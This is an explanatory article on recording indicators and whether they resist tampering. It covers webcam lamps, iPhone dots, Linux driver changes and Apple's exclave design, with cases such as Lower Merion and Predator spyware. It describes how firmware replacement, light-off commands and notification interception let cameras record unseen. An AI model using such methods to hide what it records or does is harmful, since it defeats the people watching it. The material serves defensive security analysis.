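# Tamper-resistant hardware indicators that an AI system is recording or acting

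## What a recording light claims and who relies on it

A recording indicator is a light, sound or on-screen mark that signals what a device is doing at that moment, usually running its camera or microphone. Many laptops have a small lamp beside the lens, phones show a coloured dot at the top of the screen, and some smart glasses have a light in the frame. People need these indicators because a camera, unlike a keyboard, takes in information without anyone touching it. Brocker and Checkoway (2014) point out in *iSeeYou*, a Johns Hopkins University study of laptop cameras, that users typically don't know a sensor is running unless its designers built in an indicator. AI systems raise the same problem in new places. They can watch through ordinary cameras, act through a person's accounts and send data to distant servers, and someone nearby may see none of it.

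A laptop owner who sees that the camera light is off would like to conclude that nobody is watching, and the manufacturer encourages this. Apple states on its support page *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover* that it engineered the camera so that it cannot activate without the light also turning on, and adds: "This is how you can tell if your camera is on." If that is exactly right, the owner can conclude only that the camera is not running now. The light doesn't show whether the microphone is on or what the camera did ten minutes ago. When the light is on, it doesn't identify the program using the camera or the person receiving the pictures.

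Even the narrow conclusion depends on a chain with four links. The sensor starts working. A signal, which may be a voltage on a wire or a message between two programs, carries that fact to the light. The light comes on. Then a person has to see it and know what it means. Someone can reprogram the part that sends the signal, or put tape over the lamp, or simply be looking out of the window. Comparing the state of the sensor with the state of the light gives four possibilities:

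| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor active | Correct warning | Silent capture |
| Sensor idle | False alarm | Correct all-clear |

An indicator exists to prevent silent capture, in which the sensor is active while the indicator is off. A false alarm, in which the indicator is on while nothing it signals is happening, does less harm each time, but people who see enough false alarms may stop looking at the indicator.

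Suppose a camera's owner thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is secretly running. Suppose also that the light never comes on when the camera is off, and that it fails to come on in one secret session out of ten. Seeing the light dark should then lower the owner's estimate to about 1 in 1,000. But this assumes the failures are accidental. An intruder who can switch off the light will do it every time, so if that is the threat, a dark light should leave the estimate at 1 in 100.

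What an intruder can do depends largely on which software they control. The operating system restricts what an ordinary program can use, and the program normally has to request access to the camera. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls all ordinary programs and most of the hardware. A program with administrator privileges, called "root" on many systems, can often alter the kernel, which is why Brocker and Checkoway concede that root-level malware could in theory get round any defence placed there. Firmware is software stored inside a component, such as a camera, that runs that component. Someone who rewrites a camera's firmware can change how the camera behaves while the rest of the computer works as before.

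### Lower Merion and Miss Teen USA

In 2008 the Lower Merion School District, in suburban Philadelphia, began issuing MacBooks to its high school students, eventually handing out about 2,300. Staff managed the laptops remotely with software that included TheftTrack, a feature for tracing stolen machines. Once a technician activated it on a laptop, TheftTrack could take a webcam photo and a screenshot at set intervals. The district did not tell families about this. One principal later recalled asking whether it should, and being told that this would make the feature less effective.

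A pupil and his parents sued in February 2010, and the district hired the law firm Ballard Spahr to investigate. The firm's *Report of Independent Investigation* (2010) counted 30,564 webcam photographs and 27,428 screenshots. About 87 percent of the recovered images came from 12 laptops on which staff had left the tracking running after the laptops were found. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had used the feature to spy on pupils, but they could not determine forensically how often staff had looked at the images. The district agreed that October to pay $610,000 to settle two lawsuits, according to Education Week's *Pa. District Settles Lawsuit Over Webcam Surveillance* (2010), and prosecutors declined to bring charges. The lawyer for one pupil said the software had photographed his client 400 times in two weeks.

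The light came on briefly with each photograph, and pupils and teachers noticed. Some teachers covered their lenses. In September 2009 a technician dismissed a question about disabling a laptop's camera by writing that it "can NOT be used without the little green light being on", so people would know. This was true of TheftTrack, although Brocker and Checkoway later showed that other software could make this generation of MacBook film with its light off. But he wrongly assumed that people who saw the light would know what was happening.

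The green light made people suspicious but didn't give them enough information to act on. Ballard Spahr explain that it came on whenever any program used the camera, including for video chat. A flicker could therefore have a harmless cause, though it wasn't a false alarm as the table defines one, since the camera was active. Staff turned on image tracking only 76 times over two school years, and the investigators thought an unexplained flicker on a laptop outside those cases was highly unlikely to have come from TheftTrack. In January 2009, two pupils asked their principal whether the district could photograph them remotely. He said that it could but did so only for laptops reported stolen, which he believed. The lawsuit came thirteen months later and began with a pupil's allegation that an assistant principal had confronted him with a webcam picture taken in his home.

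In the second case, the victim said the light never came on. In August 2013 Cassidy Wolf, the new Miss Teen USA, described on NBC's Today how a stranger had taken over her webcam months earlier, photographed her in her bedroom and threatened to publish the pictures unless she "performed" for him. The culprit, a college student from Temecula, California, received 18 months in prison. He had broken into as many as 150 online accounts and used hacking software to turn on victims' cameras, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Temecula Student Sentenced To Federal Prison In ‘Sextortion’ Case*.

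After the arrest, IBTimes' *19-Year-Old Arrested In The ‘Sextortion’ Case Of Cassidy Wolf, Miss Teen USA* repeated Wolf's remark that she had no idea anyone was watching because the camera's light had stayed off. The camera may have captured video without turning on the light, or the light may have come on without her noticing, which would call for a different remedy. The security writer Cluley, in *Webcam hacker threatens Miss Teen USA*, doubted at the time that the light had stayed off. He didn't know what computer she had, but in his experience hardware controlled the light on most PCs and Macs. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention the light, but it advises people to cover their webcams when not using them, a precaution that doesn't depend on the light.

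Later accounts have conflated the Lower Merion and Wolf cases. TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide*, for example, says both revealed that software could keep an old MacBook's light off. That claim is wrong about Lower Merion and unproven about Wolf.

### Who looks at the light, and who wants it dark

The Lower Merion pupils were using laptops that belonged to the organisation taking the pictures, so it helps to distinguish the people who rely on an indicator from those who might want to defeat it.

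A user has the device in front of them and can learn what its light means, check its settings or tape over its lens. A bystander is within range of a device they don't own or control, like a parent walking through the room behind a school laptop. Bystanders can rely only on what they can see from where they are, and they may never have seen that model before. An overseer is a developer, auditor, regulator or foreign inspector responsible for checking an AI system. Overseers are often elsewhere and may arrive months later, when the light is useful to them only if some record of it survives. The Lower Merion investigators faced a small version of this problem, because they could recover commands and images from the district's systems but had to ask people what they remembered about the light.

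Of the people who want the light off, the most familiar is the remote intruder, who works through software and never touches the device. Brocker and Checkoway quote forum posts in which such intruders complain that the light frightens their victims and ask, without much hope, how to disable it. On an iPhone, the indicator is a dot that the operating system draws on the screen. Ordinary apps cannot control it, but Avraham and Ke (2026), in *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators*, found that the commercial spyware Predator can hide it. They stress that this is not a new flaw in the system, because Predator hides the dot only after someone has broken into the phone by other means. The phone otherwise works normally, as AppleInsider noted in its report on the finding, so the user gets no other hint.

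Until 2019, owners of Google's Nest home cameras could turn off the status light in the settings. Even if no intruder could disable such a light, it would not warn a visitor whose host had turned it off. Google then withdrew the option, and Gizmodo reported that many owners were demanding full refunds. The change probably helped against intruders too, since malware may be able to change any setting that the user can. It did not constrain Google, which had removed the option from cameras already in people's homes and could presumably restore it.

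The maker decides what the light is for. Meta has added a safeguard to its smart glasses against owners who tamper with the recording light. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had also built prototype glasses with a "super sensing" feature, which collects audio continuously and takes a photograph every few seconds. Meta executives did not want the light on while the feature ran, according to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026). UploadVR's *Meta Still Internally Debating Privacy Of Always-On AI Glasses* interpreted the same report to mean that the company had not yet settled the question, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that it does not comment on internal prototypes. If Meta sold the glasses in that form, they would record bystanders with the light off, even if the safeguard stopped all tampering by owners.

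Calling an indicator "unspoofable" means little without saying who can't spoof it. Security researchers state what they assume an attacker can do in a threat model. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, a short entry in the company's security guide, specifies the attacker. It covers the MacBook Neo, a laptop that shows a mark on its screen instead of the lamp used on other MacBooks. Apple designed the indicator to prevent "any untrusted software", even with root or kernel privileges, from using the camera without visibly lighting the mark. This is a strong claim about remote intruders, but it doesn't extend to software that Apple trusts or to an owner who covers the mark with tape.

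How secure a recording light is depends on who can access its controls, and its appearance is a poor guide to that. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) describes an initial presumption that a separate lamp must be significantly more secure than a dot on a screen, and a change of mind after reading about the design.

### The argument in five premises

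A person who relies on an indicator is relying, knowingly or not, on an argument with five premises:

1. The activity cannot happen without producing the signal.
2. The party being checked cannot suppress or forge the signal.
3. Someone notices the signal and understands it.
4. The signal stands for what people care about.
5. Those who rely on the signal can verify that premises 1 and 2 hold.

Everything in the list applies beyond cameras. The activity could be an AI agent sending an email or moving files out of a data centre, and the party being checked could be the AI system, the company running it or a government. Forgery hardly matters for a webcam light, but it matters much more for a label meant to show whether a person or a machine is acting.

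If premise 1 or 2 is false, silent capture becomes possible. In Lower Merion the light worked, but premise 3 failed because people saw it and couldn't tell what it meant. Premise 4 can fail even when everyone understands the signal correctly. Biometric Update noticed that Meta, in announcing its safeguards, tied the light to photographs and video captured "for your gallery" and did not promise that it would come on whenever the cameras or microphones feed an AI service. A bystander may therefore be unable to tell from the light whether the glasses are analysing them.

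Premise 5 is easy to overlook, because an indicator can be accurate even if the people looking at it have no way to know that. TidBITS concedes that Apple's security guide cannot convince someone who believes Apple is lying, but argues that a lie would come out because so many researchers and criminals examine the company's products. This argument has some merit, and Brocker and Checkoway were outsiders who did check. But they reported the flaw to Apple in 2013, about five years after the last of the affected cameras and four years after a technician in Lower Merion had assured a colleague, in capital letters, that no such thing could happen.

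## Lights wired to the camera and lights run by software

The technician in Lower Merion would have been right if the laptop's light had shared a power line with the camera's image sensor, the chip that forms the picture, but Apple had wired it differently. Premise 1, that the activity cannot happen without producing the signal, depends largely on how the light is connected to the sensor. Manufacturers make this connection in three main ways.

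A power-line light runs on the same circuit as the camera's sensor, so it is on whenever the sensor has power. Software does not control it, so an intruder would have to physically alter the circuit to film with the light off.

With a firmware light, a small processor inside the camera turns on the light when it starts the sensor. Microsoft's Surface computers appear to work this way. According to Windows Central's *Here's why Surface PCs don't have physical camera shutters*, Stevie Bathiche, a senior engineer at Microsoft, said the light is "not software-controlled" because the camera itself controls it. He presumably meant that Windows doesn't control it, since a camera's processor normally runs its own software. An intruder who can take over that software, or send it a command it accepts, can keep the light off while the camera records.

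A drawn mark is an indicator that the operating system displays on the screen, like the dots on an iPhone. Windows has a setting that displays one on devices with no camera light. To hide a drawn mark, an intruder has to control either the part of the operating system that draws it or the part that reports that the camera is on, which usually requires kernel access.

Some physical lamps depend on the operating system as much as an on-screen indicator does. On many newer laptop cameras, the kernel controls the lamp through a separate line. In a mailing-list exchange, Koteles (2025) quotes a Linux developer who explained that he and his colleagues had deliberately made it impossible to switch off this lamp while the camera is streaming. That stops ordinary programs from turning it off, but someone who controls the kernel could remove this restriction.

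### The interlock in Apple's older cameras

Brocker and Checkoway studied the iSight camera that Apple built into the iMac G5 and the early Intel iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros until about 2008. They circulated their findings in 2013 and presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2014.

The iSight had an image sensor and a small processor that passed its pictures to the computer. A wire from the processor to the sensor carried a standby signal, and the sensor sent pictures only when the processor turned that signal off. Apple's engineers attached the lamp to the same wire, so the voltage change that started the sensor also lit the lamp. Engineers call this a hardware interlock, wiring meant to make it electrically impossible for a sensor to run without its light. The wire could carry only one voltage at a time, so it seemed that even faulty firmware couldn't start the sensor and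 leave the lamp dark.

But some of the sensor's settings allowed it to ignore the standby signal. Brocker and Checkoway wrote new firmware for the processor that changed those settings, so the signal controlled only the lamp and the camera could film with the lamp off. The indicator failed because Apple had tied the lamp to a signal that the sensor normally responded to, which is a weaker guarantee than tying it to the sensor's activity.

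Replacing the firmware was easy. The camera didn't store its own copy, so the Mac sent one each time the camera powered up. Almost any program could then replace that copy at any time, without administrator rights. The program did have to run outside the App Sandbox, a set of restrictions that Apple places on apps, but at the time few programs from outside the Mac App Store used the sandbox, and malware authors had no reason to opt in.

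Apple couldn't have solved the problem by sending out better firmware, because the processor chip handled replacement requests in a way that no firmware could block. Brocker and Checkoway compared four possible defences:

| Defence | Usable on existing Macs | Stops an ordinary program | Stops a program with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| New camera firmware | Yes | No | No |
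| App Sandbox | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| iSightDefender | Yes | Yes | No |

The last of these, iSightDefender, was their own addition to the Mac's kernel, which they released for free. It blocked requests to replace the camera's firmware and logged each attempt. One of the two spent more than an hour looking for a fault in their demonstration program before noticing from the log that iSightDefender was blocking it. With iSightDefender installed, an intruder needed administrator rights to replace the firmware. This was a real improvement, but much less protection than the wiring had seemed to offer. Apple's staff contacted the pair several times after receiving the report but did not tell them of any plan for a fix.

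Brocker and Checkoway may not have been the first to film with the light off. Gruber (2016) quotes a 2013 press report in which Marcus Thomas, a former assistant director at the FBI, said that the bureau had been able to do so for several years. Thomas, as quoted, didn't identify the computers or the method, so his remark is weak evidence about any particular camera. The same press report suggested that similar techniques could work on newer machines from many manufacturers, but Brocker and Checkoway made no claim either way about later cameras in their paper.

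Apple seems to have responded by moving to a power-line light. The most detailed account is a November 2024 comment on Hacker News by axoltl, who claimed to have been Apple's security architect for the redesign. According to axoltl, MacBooks made after 2014 contain a custom power chip that powers the lamp whenever the sensor has power, with no firmware involved. Because lamps vary, Apple adjusts the brightness of each one by switching it rapidly on and off. The chip also sets a minimum brightness, without which an intruder might have dimmed the lamp until nobody could see it.

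This fits Apple's public statement that the camera cannot activate without the light. Another commenter objected that no outside researcher had confirmed the design by examining the hardware. axoltl conceded that readers had no reason to trust an anonymous post and welcomed an independent check. One account of the redesign therefore comes from Apple and the other from someone who claims to have worked there, so premise 5 is weaker than premise 1.

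### The ThinkPad, and lamps with an off switch

In *Lights Out*, a talk at a security conference in Seoul, Konovalov (2024) showed that the camera in the ThinkPad X230, an older Lenovo laptop, could record with its lamp off. The camera's firmware controlled the lamp directly, with no interlock, and software on the laptop could overwrite that firmware through the camera's internal connection. Konovalov changed the firmware so that the lamp could stay dark during recording. Malicious software could do the same without anyone opening the case. According to Thinkst's *Lights Out* (2024), a summary of the talk, the camera module also appears in a few other classic ThinkPads and keeps recording after the lamp has gone out.

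Both lights depended on firmware that an intruder could replace. The 2008 MacBook's design was still better in theory, because its engineers had tried to make the light turn on whenever the sensor did.

Konovalov divides the weaknesses of such cameras into three classes. In the first, the camera has a built-in command that turns off its light. In the second, an intruder can replace the firmware, as on the MacBook and the ThinkPad. In the third, the camera blocks replacement firmware, but the genuine firmware has a bug that lets an intruder take control of it.

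Lenovo told Konovalov that old, discontinued machines such as the X230 did not validate firmware updates, and that its cameras had checked digital signatures since 2019. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a camera that checks for Lenovo's signature can reject firmware from anyone else. The check gives no protection if the genuine firmware has a bug or is designed to let a command switch off the lamp. Konovalov therefore advises manufacturers to make the lamp come on whenever the sensor has power, even if they already check signatures.

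He demonstrated all this on one type of camera. He thinks software control of the lamp is "highly likely possible" wherever the lamp is not tied to the sensor's power, but this is an expert's judgement, and we can't tell from it how many laptops have such a lamp.

Some webcams still have a built-in way for software to turn off the privacy light. Ribalda (2026), proposing a change to Linux's webcam driver, wrote that any application with access to the camera can currently alter the light on some webcams, and called this a security flaw. Once a program has permission to use the camera, an intruder doesn't have to break into anything to change the light. Ribalda wanted the kernel to block the relevant commands by default, but to let administrators lift the block for a year or two while developers found out who still needed to.

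Some people have reasons to turn the lamp off. Ribalda had heard from users whose webcam lamps reflected in their glasses and from parents who used a webcam as a baby monitor and found that the lamp disturbed their child's sleep. He pointed out that tape would solve the second problem. Gergo Koteles, another developer, gave pet cameras and surveillance cameras as further examples. He also objected that manufacturers use different commands, so the kernel would need an ever-growing list of commands to block. Ribalda answered that he wanted the list to be as complete as possible, but such a list protects only against commands that someone has already found.

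In 2013, Brocker and Checkoway criticised a Logitech webcam for letting users turn off its indicator light. Logitech has since removed the option from newer versions of its software, and Ribalda quotes a company representative telling a customer that the light cannot be disabled because it is there for security. But changing the software doesn't remove the command from cameras already in use. Blocking the command in the kernel would protect those cameras too, at least on Linux.

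In the discussion of an earlier version of the change (Ribalda, 2025), the developer Mauro Carvalho Chehab suggested protecting the block with secure boot, a feature that makes a computer refuse to start a kernel without an approved signature. If a Linux distributor built the block permanently into a signed kernel, even an administrator could not remove it without first turning off secure boot in the machine's startup settings. But secure boot checks the kernel only as it loads, so an intruder who found a flaw in the running kernel might still be able to send the command.

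### When the operating system draws the mark

Since 2020, the iPhone has shown a green dot when an app is using the camera, with or without the microphone, and an orange dot when an app is using only the microphone. When a sensor starts or stops, the system notifies the program that runs the home screen, which draws or removes the dot.

Predator, the commercial spyware that Avraham and Ke analysed for the security company Jamf in February 2026, makes the home-screen program discard the notification that a sensor is in use before acting on it. Camera and microphone notifications reach the program by the same route, so a single intervention hides both dots. Avraham and Ke also found the remains of an abandoned approach that would have attacked the display of the dots and needed a separate intervention for each part of the display.

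As on the old MacBook, the attack broke the signal between the sensor and the indicator, but it required far more access. An ordinary program was enough on the MacBook, while Predator's operators must already control the iPhone's kernel and be able to insert code into its system programs. Because the technique is not a new flaw in iOS, Apple had no specific flaw to patch, although it can keep closing the routes spyware uses to get into phones.

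Predator's component for recording internet calls can't hide the orange dot, so the operators have to activate the hiding component first. If they forgot, the victim would presumably see the dot. Customers of commercial spyware usually choose their targets, and AppleInsider concluded that the dots still work for most users. That is fair, but it does little to reassure a journalist or dissident who has reason to expect this kind of attack.

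It is also unclear which phones are vulnerable. heise online's *MacBook Neo*, an article about Apple's newer indicators, reported that Predator could hide the dots at least in iOS 18, but that nobody knew whether it could do so on the iPhone 16 and later models, whose chips can support a more isolated design. If Apple had sent the camera and microphone notifications by different routes, Predator would have had to interfere with both, which would have been a modest amount of extra work for an intruder who already controls the kernel.

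Indicators that software draws on the screen can fail without any attacker. Apple disclosed in *About the security content of iOS 18.6 and iPadOS 18.6* (2025) that the indicators for microphone or camera access "may not be correctly displayed" on earlier versions. It listed the bug, CVE-2025-43217, under accessibility features and fixed it in July 2025, describing the fix only as additional logic.

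The notice is too brief to show whether a dot failed to appear, appeared when it shouldn't have, or appeared in the wrong place. The vulnerability-tracking site Intruder lists a severity of 4 out of 10, with a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on the phone's data or operation. That fits recording without a dot better than a false alarm, but it is weak evidence. In any of these cases, people who relied on the dots couldn't tell they were unreliable until Apple announced the fix.

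Windows 11 has an optional notice that appears when the camera turns on, which could help on a laptop whose camera light is missing or broken. By design, the notice disappears while the camera is still running, as Neowin's *Windows 11 has a hidden camera privacy indicator* explains. Someone who glances at the screen a minute into a recording won't see the notice, though they can look up recent camera use in the settings.

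### How much a power-line light would solve

These failures are a good reason to wire the lamp to the sensor's power, without software control. A self-described hardware engineer, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Camera Indicator Lights* (2026), preferred a lamp built into the camera because Apple's on-screen indicator is more complex and so gives attackers more to attack. A lamp wired to the sensor's power would have defeated the published attacks on the MacBook and the ThinkPad, since neither involved touching the circuit. It would also have made Logitech's off switch impossible.

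The wiring details matter, however. Brocker and Checkoway sketched three places to attach the lamp. The first is the sensor's power supply. The second is the reset line, which can hold the whole sensor chip inactive between recordings, but the camera must then reconfigure the sensor before each use, causing a slight delay. The third is the set of timing signals that accompany the images as they leave the sensor. These signals follow the flow of images most closely, but on many sensors the settings can change what the signals mean, and a careless design would repeat Apple's mistake with the standby wire.

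Very short captures are harder to deal with. If an intruder takes one photograph a minute at 30 frames a second, a lamp lit only for that single frame would be on for less than 0.1 percent of the time, and few people would see it. The lamp therefore needs to stay on after the sensor stops. According to axoltl in the discussion with aftbit, Apple's power chip keeps it lit for at least three seconds, which in this example would raise the figure to at least 5 percent.

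A company that makes millions of laptops might prefer a custom chip to a simple capacitor, which stores a little charge, for keeping the lamp on. Replying to a commenter who suggested a capacitor, axoltl wrote that capacitors can differ from their rated value by 20 percent and lamps need different voltages, so some lamps would stay on for three seconds and others for five. The lamp would also fade out slowly, and it would come on slightly late because the capacitor would have to charge first. Another reader pointed out that a large enough capacitor might not fit in a laptop's lid.

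Keeping the lamp lit for three seconds helps only if someone is looking. One commenter worried more about photographs taken while he was away from the screen. Another replied that leaving the lamp on for 24 hours after each frame would be no better, because people would get used to seeing it lit. However the lamp is wired, keeping it on longer makes a short capture easier to notice but also lengthens the false alarm, when the lamp is on and the sensor is idle.

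Many Windows laptops also have a second, infrared camera for recognising the owner's face, and a light on the main camera's power line would not show when the infrared camera is on. Microsoft's *Camera privacy shutters and kill switches*, a guide for manufacturers, requires a visible light for both cameras. If the infrared camera's illuminator gives off a visible glow, Microsoft accepts that as the signal, although it recommends turning on the ordinary light as well.

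Microsoft requires a light to be on while the camera's image processor is capturing data from the sensor. As stated, the rule leaves the manufacturer to decide how to connect the light, so one controlled by firmware could pass if it works correctly in the test. Manufacturers have some reason to avoid the expense of a new circuit, particularly in cameras that combine the sensor and processor on one chip. Brocker and Checkoway expected such chips to offer fewer secure options, because designers dislike reserving a pin for a single purpose. Manufacturers also cannot add wiring through an update, so owners of older laptops have to rely on software defences or cover the camera with tape.

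Microphones pose the most serious difficulty. Laptop microphones have generally had no light, although Brocker and Checkoway note that separate USB microphones often have one. A light wired to the power line would work for a microphone that is off most of the time. But a device that listens for a wake word, a spoken phrase that activates its assistant, has to keep its microphone powered. The light would be on all day, and the owner couldn't tell from it whether the device was recording a conversation.

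A useful light would come on only when the device did more than wait for the wake phrase, such as saving the sound or sending it elsewhere. That depends on how a processor handles the sound. The microphone has power in both cases, so a light wired to its power line could not show the difference. A manufacturer could put the listening in a separate chip and wire the light to the connection through which sound leaves that chip. The owner would then have to trust that the chip releases sound only after the phrase, or at least that it releases none by another route.

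Cameras that watch continuously raise the same difficulty. Microsoft applies different light requirements when only a dedicated chip is using a laptop's camera, to sense whether somebody is there. Once a sensor is always on, some processor has to decide which uses to signal, and the indicator's security depends on how well the designers can protect that processor from everything else on the device. An isolated part of the chip controls Apple's newest on-screen indicator, which covers the microphone as well as the camera. Guilherme Rambo, a developer whom Daring Fireball quotes, considers it almost as secure as a hardware lamp and counts the microphone coverage as a bonus, since the lamp on other MacBooks covers only the camera.

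## Indicators drawn by an isolated part of the chip

Predator's operators could hide the iPhone's dots because they already controlled the kernel and could intercept the notifications that made the dots appear. Premise 2 requires a signal that the party being checked cannot suppress or forge. Against an intruder who controls the kernel, the indicator has to come from a part of the device that the kernel can't control. That part must also withhold the camera's images until the indicator is showing. Otherwise the intruder could collect the images without that part ever being notified that the camera was on.

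Computer scientists call this kind of protected channel a trusted path. It lets a person communicate with the trusted part of a computer in a way that no other program can imitate. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computers that required some systems to have a trusted path for logging in, so that a program couldn't collect passwords with a fake login screen. Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows works the same way. Ordinary programs can't intercept that key combination, so a user who presses it before logging in knows that the next screen comes from Windows. A recording indicator needs a trusted path only from the machine to the person, but it can't rely on the kernel as Ctrl+Alt+Delete does, because the intruder may control the kernel.

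### Enclaves and exclaves

A secure enclave is a processor, or a protected region of one, that the main operating system cannot read or alter. Apple's version is a separate subsystem on the same chip as the main processor, with its own start-up code, encryption engine and protected memory. Apple designed it to keep sensitive data safe even when an attacker has taken over the main kernel, according to the company's *The Secure Enclave*.

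The Secure Enclave protects keys and login information, while the similarly named secure exclaves protect camera and microphone data as the device processes it, according to MacTechNews' *Apple nennt Details zur HomeView-Personenerkennung über die "Secure Exclaves"*. Recognising faces in a video stream takes a lot of computing power. Exclaves can therefore use the full main processor, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (2026), although they run there under their own operating system.

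Sharing a processor with the kernel is risky because a kernel normally controls which programs can read which parts of memory. Apple gave that control to a separate component with higher privileges than the kernel, the Secure Page Table Monitor. Mac OTAKARA's *常時マイク・カメラオンの時代に、Appleはいかにして「プライバシーの矛盾」を破綻させずに解決したのか？* (2026), a Japanese account of the design, explains that the monitor labels each page of memory by owner. The kernel can't relabel a page that belongs to the exclaves or make it readable to itself.

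The exclaves run on a microkernel, a very small kernel that leaves most work to separate programs. Apple first built it for sensitive components such as the Secure Enclave. To use a resource, a program needs a handle that identifies the resource and authorises access to it. When the device starts, one program sets up the exclaves' communication channels, distributes the handles and then deletes itself. According to Mac OTAKARA, nothing can create a new channel after that.

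Apple also restricts what can pass through these channels. In the HomeView, a home display that can recognise up to six people, exclaves compare nearby faces and voices with those of enrolled users. They pass a person's identity, position and a confidence score to the main operating system, and discard the pictures and sound.

### From request to picture

*Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises Apple's post of 12 November 2026, which describes two modes. In ambient mode, exclaves process the sensor's data and release only specified results, such as whether they have recognised an enrolled user. In active mode, they can release the full video or sound to the main operating system, and an indicator alerts the user to this.

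Suppose someone starts a video call on an iPhone that has this design. The sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The app asks the operating system for the camera, and the operating system passes a request to the exclaves.
2. The camera's pictures go into memory that the kernel cannot read.
3. An exclave draws the mark on the screen.
4. A display exclave checks that the mark's pixels are bright enough and that nearby pixels don't obscure it.
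5. A component called the Exclave Indicator Controller confirms that the mark is on and has been visible for long enough.
6. The controller lets the pictures through to the operating system, which passes them to the app.

The HomeView has a lamp, so the controller lights it directly and makes sure that it is bright enough to see.

The order of these steps protects the user. On the iPhones that Predator attacked, an intruder could let the data through and block only the notification. In the exclave design, blocking the indicator should also block the pictures. Mac OTAKARA adds that exclaves run on processor time that the main kernel gives them, so an intruder who controls the kernel could presumably withhold that time. This would stop the camera from delivering pictures, but it would not let the intruder record unnoticed.

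Step 5 also helps with very short captures. The power chip in newer MacBooks keeps the lamp lit after such a capture ends, whereas Apple's exclaves release no picture until the mark is visible.

The same rule applies to the microphone when someone says "Hey Siri" to an iPhone 18 Pro. A low-power processor listens for something resembling the phrase, then wakes the main processor, where an exclave checks the sound with a more accurate model. If the exclave finds the phrase, it sends the main operating system only a signal to start Siri. Siri has to request the microphone to get any sound, and that request turns on the indicator.

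### From the M4 iPad Pro to the MacBook Neo

Apple worked on exclaves for years before explaining them. In a comment on Schneier on Security, Rick Auricchio wrote that his son, an Apple software engineer, had worked on the indicator system from 2021 to 2024. He added that the system also checks that a physical screen is connected, so that the indicator can be shown. According to an article excerpted in Tsai's *Apple Exclaves*, the word "exclave" seems to have first appeared in Apple's published source code in 2023. The first chips with working exclaves were the M4, introduced in the iPad Pro in May 2024, and the A18, introduced in the iPhone 16 that September.

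Outsiders then had to reconstruct the design from source code and system files. *Modern iOS Security Features* (2025) describes a controller that appears to start and stop the sensors and manage the memory that holds their data. The paper also describes a component for a "secure indicator light" and speculates that it communicates directly with the display's own processor, bypassing the kernel. This is weak support for premise 5, which requires that people relying on a signal can verify it, because skilled researchers could see that Apple had built something of the right kind but not whether it worked as intended.

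The MacBook Neo, which Apple released in March 2026, made the question more pressing because its owners rely entirely on a mark drawn on the screen to know when the camera is on. In its security guide, Apple says the architecture is "designed to prevent" untrusted software, even if it controls the kernel, from "engaging the camera without also visibly lighting" that mark.

That wording leaves out a good deal:

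- The microphone. An intruder could record sound without contradicting anything in the sentence.
- Software that Apple trusts, including the exclaves and any update that Apple signs.
- People with physical access, who could alter the hardware.
- Forged marks. A program could draw its own green dot while the camera is off.
- Whether anyone sees the mark, which program has the camera and where the pictures go.

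"Designed to prevent" is also a statement of intent. A bug in the design would embarrass Apple without making the sentence false.

*Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a passage from the November post in which Apple's goal is to give users a "tamper-resistant signal whenever their sensors are fully active". "Fully active" is narrower than "engaging the camera", the wording Apple has published for the Neo, since a HomeView can watch a room in ambient mode with no indicator lit.

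Pogorelec's list of devices with this protection includes both the camera and microphone indicators on the iPhone Duo and the two iPhone 18 Pro models, but only the camera indicator on the HomeView and the MacBook Neo. The iPhone 16 and iPhone 16 Pro aren't on the list, although the iPhone 16's chip supports exclaves and the 16 Pro has the same A18 Pro chip as the Neo. Apple may protect the indicators on those phones too, but the chip alone doesn't establish that. The list also conflicts with Guilherme Rambo's statement that the Neo's design covers its microphone indicator. Rambo may have seen this in the software, but Apple's written guarantee for the Neo mentions only the camera, so Neo owners should probably not assume that the microphone indicator is protected.

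### A protected mark or a wired lamp

John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, worried that malicious software with enough privileges could draw over an on-screen indicator. He changed his mind after Rambo explained that an exclave draws the indicator directly on the screen hardware and that the kernel can communicate with exclaves only through a very limited set of requests. Gruber concluded that the indicators on the Neo and on recent iPhones are very secure. The security writer Bruce Schneier linked to the article in March 2026 and praised the design, but many of his readers disagreed.

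A reader named Dmitriy asked what would stop malicious code from painting over the mark as soon as the exclave had drawn it. Neither Gruber nor Rambo had addressed this. Apple's November post does, at least for the iPhone, where the display exclave checks the mark's pixels before the controller releases any pictures. Pogorelec doesn't describe an equivalent check on the Neo, although the word "visibly" in Apple's guarantee implies there is one.

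Another reader, Nicholas, pointed out that a full-screen game could surround a green mark with green, so that nobody would notice the mark even though it was present and bright. Apple's test for nearby pixels might catch this, depending on what the company counts as obscuring the mark, but a test of brightness alone would not. Nicholas also objected more broadly that other programs use the same screen as the mark, so they can disguise or imitate it. The Neo's mark is therefore not a trusted path in the strict sense. Imitation matters less than disguise because a fake mark causes a false alarm, while a disguised one lets recording go unnoticed. However, an intruder who caused enough false alarms could teach people to ignore the real mark. The HomeView's lamp avoids both problems.

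Like the hardware engineer quoted earlier, a reader called Steve preferred simpler hardware, citing Schneier's own maxim that "the worst enemy of security is complexity". While a wired lamp needs only a circuit, the mark on an iPhone needs the memory monitor, the microkernel, the indicator controller and the display exclave, and a mistake in any of them might let an intruder suppress it. Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small, which means limiting how much has to work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

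Mac OTAKARA reports that Apple used formal verification on the microkernel, which means proving mathematically that the code behaves as a precise specification requires. This can rule out whole classes of mistakes that testing would miss. The proof the article describes covers the microkernel, but the exclaves that handle pictures and check the mark are separate programs running on top of it. The article therefore overstates the result by presenting it as mathematically guaranteed security.

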